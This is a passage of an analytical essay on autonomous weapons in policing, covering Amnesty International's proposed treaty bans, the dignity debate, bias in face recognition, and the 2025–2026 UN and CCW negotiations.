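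At UN consultations in New York in May 2025, Amnesty shifted its argument from the weapons to their components, saying that many of the technologies behind autonomous weapons, including remote biometric recognition and predictive analytics, were "inaccurate, biased, and in some instances incompatible with international human rights law by design". Acheson (2025) quotes the statement in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them*. The words are the organisation's rather than Coyle's, since the speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) names only Amnesty for its contributions.

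Amnesty is too sweeping in calling these technologies inaccurate, given how well the replacement database software performed. Its charge of bias is sound for some products and settings. Its claim that they are incompatible by design concerns the mass surveillance that supplies their data, so it could apply even to a perfectly accurate system.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research offered a more optimistic view at the same meeting. According to Acheson, a disarmament campaigner who disagrees with it, the institute suggested building larger and more inclusive datasets or asking companies to fix their algorithms. The British tests show that large reductions in bias are possible, but not that more inclusive data produced them, because the Laboratory tested finished products, not how companies had trained them.

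Acheson objects that bigger datasets would give police and armies more information about people who never consented. Testing can be done with consent, as it was with the Laboratory's 401 volunteers, but the 180,000 custody photographs came from the Metropolitan Police's files. Privacy International adds that more data does not guarantee more accuracy, since large collections can contain the same errors and prejudices as smaller ones.

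Even with better data, the police would still decide who goes on the watchlist, and fairer software would not correct a decision to look mainly for one group. The Laboratory calculated that the mix of people police search for can affect who gets falsely matched more than the software's bias does. With a low threshold and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37 per cent of the false top matches and white men 4 per cent. When the Laboratory adjusted the searches to follow arrest numbers, Black women's share fell to 9 per cent and white men's rose to 29 per cent.

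The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people against discrimination and arbitrary interference with their privacy. Better data helps reduce discrimination but may worsen the interference with privacy. To find 10 people in the invented crowd, the camera has to scan 20,000, so everyone loses privacy, including people it never misidentifies. Privacy International argues that the use of personal data in autonomous weapons currently fails the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, partly because data-protection laws often exempt national security and defence. These exemptions do not automatically cover ordinary policing, so the legal gap is probably narrower for police weapons than for military ones. The gap could be wider at borders, which governments often treat as a matter of national security.

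The privacy argument also doesn't cover every harmful weapon. A gun that fires at any warm body may store no personal data, but it is hardly better than one that picks its targets from a watchlist.

### The two claims in "digital dehumanisation"

In 2021 Coyle described digital dehumanisation as "reducing people to data points to be processed". Connolly's paper for the campaign extends the term beyond weapons to any harmful use of such data. Her examples include algorithms that set exam grades, refuse loans or wrongly flag welfare claimants for fraud. She accepts that automated decisions about people are not always a problem, and counts weapons among the severe cases.

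The term combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that profiling will cause wrongful harm, because machines will attack people they should not. In the invented crowd, this claim concerns the 36 people the camera matched by mistake. Tests can support or weaken the claim, and better engineering can reduce the harm.

The other claim is that the process wrongs people even when the machine identifies them correctly, so it applies to the nine wanted people as well. Connolly writes that people are "processed as objects" instead of being seen as people, and no improvement in accuracy would resolve that objection.

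For most of the nine, there is a simpler, legal objection. A correct match shows who someone is, not that the person is about to kill anybody, so it cannot justify potentially lethal force. The dignity claim matters most where this objection does not apply. For example, a machine might correctly detect a man about to set off a bomb in a crowd, and shoot him when a police officer could lawfully have done the same. The dignity claim then depends on whether the machine has wronged him in a way that the officer would not have.

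### Death by machine, missile or bullet

Heyns thought that killing people with autonomous weapons violates human dignity. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) sets out his reasons. Heyns argued that the machine treats its target as an object to destroy, and that the target has no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity. He also thought that the people in whose name the machine kills are harmed, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued similarly that a machine cannot understand what the loss of a life means.

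Several philosophers and lawyers whom Sharkey discusses doubt that autonomy is what makes a weapon violate dignity. Bullets and missiles have no more understanding than autonomous weapons do. Dieter Birnbacher wants to reserve the word "dignity" for a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means. He agrees that living under autonomous weapons could cause civilians such dread that it violated their dignity, but so could living under missiles and remotely piloted drones. Adam Saxton points out that war in general sacrifices people to military aims. Ariadna Pop complains that campaigners have not explained why it is the machine's decision that offends dignity. If dignity lies in people's ability to direct their own lives, as one tradition holds, then any killing violates it.

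A defender of the dignity argument can answer that whoever fires a bullet aims it at a particular person, who at least receives a human being's attention. This answer works well for a police marksman but badly for a missile crew, who may know nothing about the people they kill. People also decide to deploy an autonomous weapon, even if they do not know whom it will hit.

Sharkey, who supports a ban, concludes that autonomous weapons offend human dignity but are not unique in doing so, and that campaigners should not rely on the dignity argument alone. She finds it more convincing to argue that machines cannot understand human situations well enough. But arguments about what machines cannot do become weaker as the machines improve, while the dignity argument, though vague, would still apply to a machine that never made a mistake.

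The argument is also stronger in policing than in the military cases that most of its critics discuss. The usual alternative to a police robot is an officer within earshot, who can hear a plea and decide to wait. A machine might also recognise the words "don't shoot" and stop, but only because someone had instructed or trained it to. Heyns wanted the person targeted to be able to appeal to someone who was free to show mercy.

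However, if autonomous weapons wrong their targets by denying them the chance to plead with a person, remotely piloted weapons can wrong people in the same way. The people beneath the drones in Port-au-Prince could not plead with the pilots either.

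## The treaty Coyle calls for and the dispute over its scope

In its April 2024 submission to the UN, Amnesty International set out the kind of treaty that Coyle had called for in her evidence to the Lords a year earlier. The treaty would:

- ban the development, production, use and trade of systems that by their nature nobody could use with meaningful human control;
- ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those that people are meant to trigger by their presence or that use human characteristics as a target profile;
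- regulate all other autonomous weapons; and
- oblige states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

The first ban would apply regardless of what the weapon targets. It might cover a ship-defence gun that altered its own limits while running, and Coyle accepted the Royal Navy's Phalanx partly because it cannot alter its limits this way. The rules for other weapons would probably resemble her 2022 conditions on area, running time and users' understanding of the target profile.

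The duty of human control would matter most in borderline cases, such as when software proposes targets and an operator has two seconds to approve each one. The operator has technically made every decision, but a court could still ask whether they understood enough to judge any of the targets.

The second ban matters most for policing. Because police use weapons almost exclusively on people, an autonomous police weapon would need a target profile that people match, such as a face, body heat or a way of moving. The ban covers all such profiles, without requiring proof that a particular weapon is inaccurate or biased. Amnesty's definition does not mention death, so it would include weapons that fire electric-shock darts as well as those that fire bullets.

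### A sentry gun, a gas drone and an interceptor

The ban would cover a gun on a border fence that fires at warm, moving shapes, because the presence of people triggers it. This would be true even if the gun fired nets. If a guard chose each target through a camera, the gun would be a remote weapon and outside the ban. The turrets at Al-Aroub would therefore stay legal, although the duty of human control might restrict the software that times their shots. A gun that fired only at vehicles would be harder to classify, because its target profile would describe a vehicle but it would hurt the people inside.

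A drone that released tear gas whenever its camera counted too many people in a square would be an anti-personnel weapon too. The ban would still apply if an officer chose the square and the hour and set the drone to gas anyone who crossed a line, since the people crossing the line would set off the gas. It would not apply if the officer watched the video and released the gas personally.

An interceptor that rams small drones over an airport or a prison targets machines, so the second ban would not cover it. It would fall under the rules for other weapons, which might limit where it could fly and require police to consider where the wreckage would land. Amnesty therefore goes slightly too far when it concludes that the ban would rule out autonomous weapons in law enforcement. The ban would rule out only those that apply force to people, which are the ones Coyle objects to.

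The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, has proposed a slightly different ban. Its working paper on the treaty's contents recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" (ICRC, 2026). The words "or used" would help if police used a weapon built to stop vehicles against people. The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, a rule that makes sense only in a treaty about war. If it applied to police, they could not use the interceptor against a hobbyist's drone over a prison, because the drone is not military by nature.

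### What a CCW protocol could do about policing

States have held most of their talks under the CCW, whose first article is a problem for Coyle's case. The original 1980 treaty mainly covered wars between states, including military occupation. In 2001 its members amended Article 1 to add civil wars and other internal armed conflicts. The amendment excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots", and isolated and sporadic violence, on the ground that these are not armed conflicts.

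A protocol with that scope would bind an army in battle but not police at a protest or border guards on routine patrol, even if they used a weapon that it banned for soldiers. Whether it applied would depend on the situation rather than on who used the weapon. Because the CCW also covers occupation, a protocol might apply to soldiers' weapons in the West Bank if Israel accepted it, although lawyers could dispute whether its rules cover breaking up a protest there.

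The amendment's seventh paragraph allows protocols adopted after 1 January 2002 to set a different scope, so states could try to write one that covers the police. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

A protocol limited to war could still indirectly restrict police use of autonomous weapons. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids its members to transfer those weapons to anyone, and a similar clause would make it harder for military autonomous weapons to reach foreign police forces. If Coyle is right that police equipment starts in the military, the clause would block one source of supply. But companies could still design autonomous weapons specifically for the police.

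### The landmine and tear-gas precedents

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty avoids the problem of scope because its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, which covers border police in peacetime as much as armies at war. It also defines the weapon much as Amnesty does, as a mine designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. This definition excludes mines designed for vehicles, the same gap that leaves out the sentry gun that fires at cars.

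The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, bans its members from using riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare but allows them for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. One reason for the ban in war was that troops under a gas attack might assume the gas was deadly and retaliate with something worse, which demonstrators could not do.

An autonomous weapons treaty could easily end up with the same split. Governments might ban the weapons in war but exempt less-lethal versions for police, especially if the negotiators came from defence and foreign ministries and had not been asked to consider protests. Coyle's insistence that lethality is the wrong measure is partly an argument against such an exemption.

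### From Geneva to New York

Coyle publicly gave up on the CCW in December 2021. Its Sixth Review Conference had just ended without an agreement on rules, after opposition from countries including Russia and the United States, although 68 countries were calling for a legal instrument. In Amnesty International UK's press release *Geneva*, she said it was time for "committed states" to "take the lead on an external process" like those that had produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. She was complaining about slow progress, and her quoted words do not mention police. But leaving the CCW would also free negotiators from its Article 1.

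No such process began. In November 2023 the CCW's members told their group of experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which did not commit them to negotiating a treaty. A handful of major military powers had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block proposals for a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, opened a second route on 2 December 2024, when it passed a resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch. The resolution set up two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to every UN member and to campaigners. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, said the consultations could cover matters that the Geneva group had not discussed in detail. At least 96 states took part, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations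 on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025).

Coyle spoke on the first day. Common Dreams' *Experts Warn Window for International Regulation on Killer Robots Is 'Rapidly Shrinking'*, which misspells her surname as "Cole", quotes her saying that autonomous weapons were increasingly a reality "on the battlefield" and that the need for robust law was becoming more pressing. That quotation is about war, but policing came up more directly at a lunchtime event on human rights, where Amnesty spoke and the programme included the use of biometric surveillance and predictive tools in weapons.

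Two weeks later Human Rights Watch (2025) told the Geneva group that its members were still discussing human control only as a way to comply with the laws of war. It added that the group's draft contained no ban on anti-personnel weapons, although many states had called for one.

### The text of September 2026

The Geneva group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The adopted version is weaker than that draft. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

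One apparent change affects human rights law. Three days before the report's adoption, the draft referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Bonnie Docherty welcomed that wording in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) because it was broad enough to include human rights law. But when the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the adopted report the following week, he described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". His phrase does not exclude human rights law altogether, since that law continues to apply in wartime, but it does exclude riots and ordinary border crossings.

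Docherty had also asked for a ban on weapons that target people and for explicit references to human rights law, but said that both could wait for negotiations. This was a reasonable way to protect a draft under attack, but it postponed the two provisions that Coyle's argument about policing most depends on.

The text keeps "lethal" in the name of the weapons it describes. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterised them by their ability to identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said in the final session that the characterisation depended on what a system could do, not on its purpose or main function. A manufacturer would therefore find it hard to exempt its gun by saying that it was intended to wound. A government could still argue that a machine that fires sponge-tipped bullets is not a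 lethal weapon.

The chair's explanation also leaves it unclear whether the characterisation covers some police weapons. It excludes a system that attacks a "specific group of targets" chosen by people, such as a particular military formation, but includes one that selects its own targets from a category people have chosen. A gun that fires at any warm body is clearly included. The answer is less clear for a gun with a watchlist of ten named suspects, because police chose the ten but the software identifies which passer-by is one of them.

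### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

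In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, described how the proposal shrank. He reported that a protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

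States therefore have until 2028 to develop an instrument whose content and legal force they have not settled. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The outcome is weaker still for policing, because even the ambitious version would have been a CCW protocol, and the drafts Løvold described were about specifying and codifying the laws of war.

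The other route, through the General Assembly, remains open. In October 2026, 163 states backed the latest resolution in its disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions are not binding, and a state can vote for more discussion without wanting a treaty, let alone one that covers its police. But the Assembly has adopted a treaty after a few states blocked it elsewhere. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, on which Coyle had worked for Amnesty, and the Assembly adopted it by a vote a few days later.

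### The case against a broad treaty

Russia told the conference's preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also claimed such weapons could reduce harm in war. Türkiye accepted the Geneva text only on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and opposed using it as a step towards a binding treaty.

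The UK government took a similar view of the law in February 2024, when it replied to the Lords committee that had heard Coyle. It declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons and maintained that international humanitarian law already provided a robust framework for regulating them. The reply concerned the armed forces, so it does not address whether existing law is adequate for police use of these weapons.

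A version of the objection does apply to policing. Amnesty says that police use of autonomous weapons would be "inherently unlawful" under existing standards, which might make a treaty seem unnecessary. One reply is that those standards mostly govern the use of force, so courts tend to apply them after someone has been hurt, whereas a treaty could stop companies from making and selling the weapons. Another is that Amnesty's reading may not prevail. The UN Human Rights Committee did not rule out a weapon that states had shown to comply with the right to life, and a police force could argue for years that its weapon met that test.

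Other governments accept that more work is needed but want to keep it within the laws of war. The UK said in September that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the subject because it grounded the talks in that law and drew on legal, military and technical expertise. One practical argument for this is that Russia and China both want the talks to stay in the CCW, and a treaty written elsewhere might not include them. Neither they nor the United States has joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they were leaving it. Adding the police to the agenda would also give reluctant governments another reason to refuse.

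That case is much weaker for a separate agreement on policing, because an army may fear giving up a weapon that its enemy keeps, but a police force that gives up autonomous guns does not become weaker than the police in neighboring countries.

### Could national law do the job?

A government can pass a law barring its police from using such weapons without anyone else's consent, and its own courts can enforce it. The European Union's AI Act already goes some way towards this. It forbids police to use live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as preventing an imminent threat to life. Even then, nobody may take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely because of a match, so a gun that fired at faces on a watchlist would almost certainly break that rule. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes,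 and its preamble excludes border control areas from the definition of public places.

Local rules in the United States can be uneven. A 2015 North Dakota law forbids lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police kill with remote-controlled robots in extreme cases, then reversed itself a week later after a public outcry. The reversal is a credit to local democracy, but another vote could undo it just as fast.

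National law is also least likely to protect the people who most need it. A government that wants automated guns to use against its own protesters will not ban them, and it may not sign a treaty either. Other countries can still refuse to supply such a government. Amnesty's first ban expressly covers production and trade, and the ban on anti-personnel weapons would need to do the same. Otherwise, a company could still sell its turret to police abroad even if its own government had forbidden domestic police to buy it.
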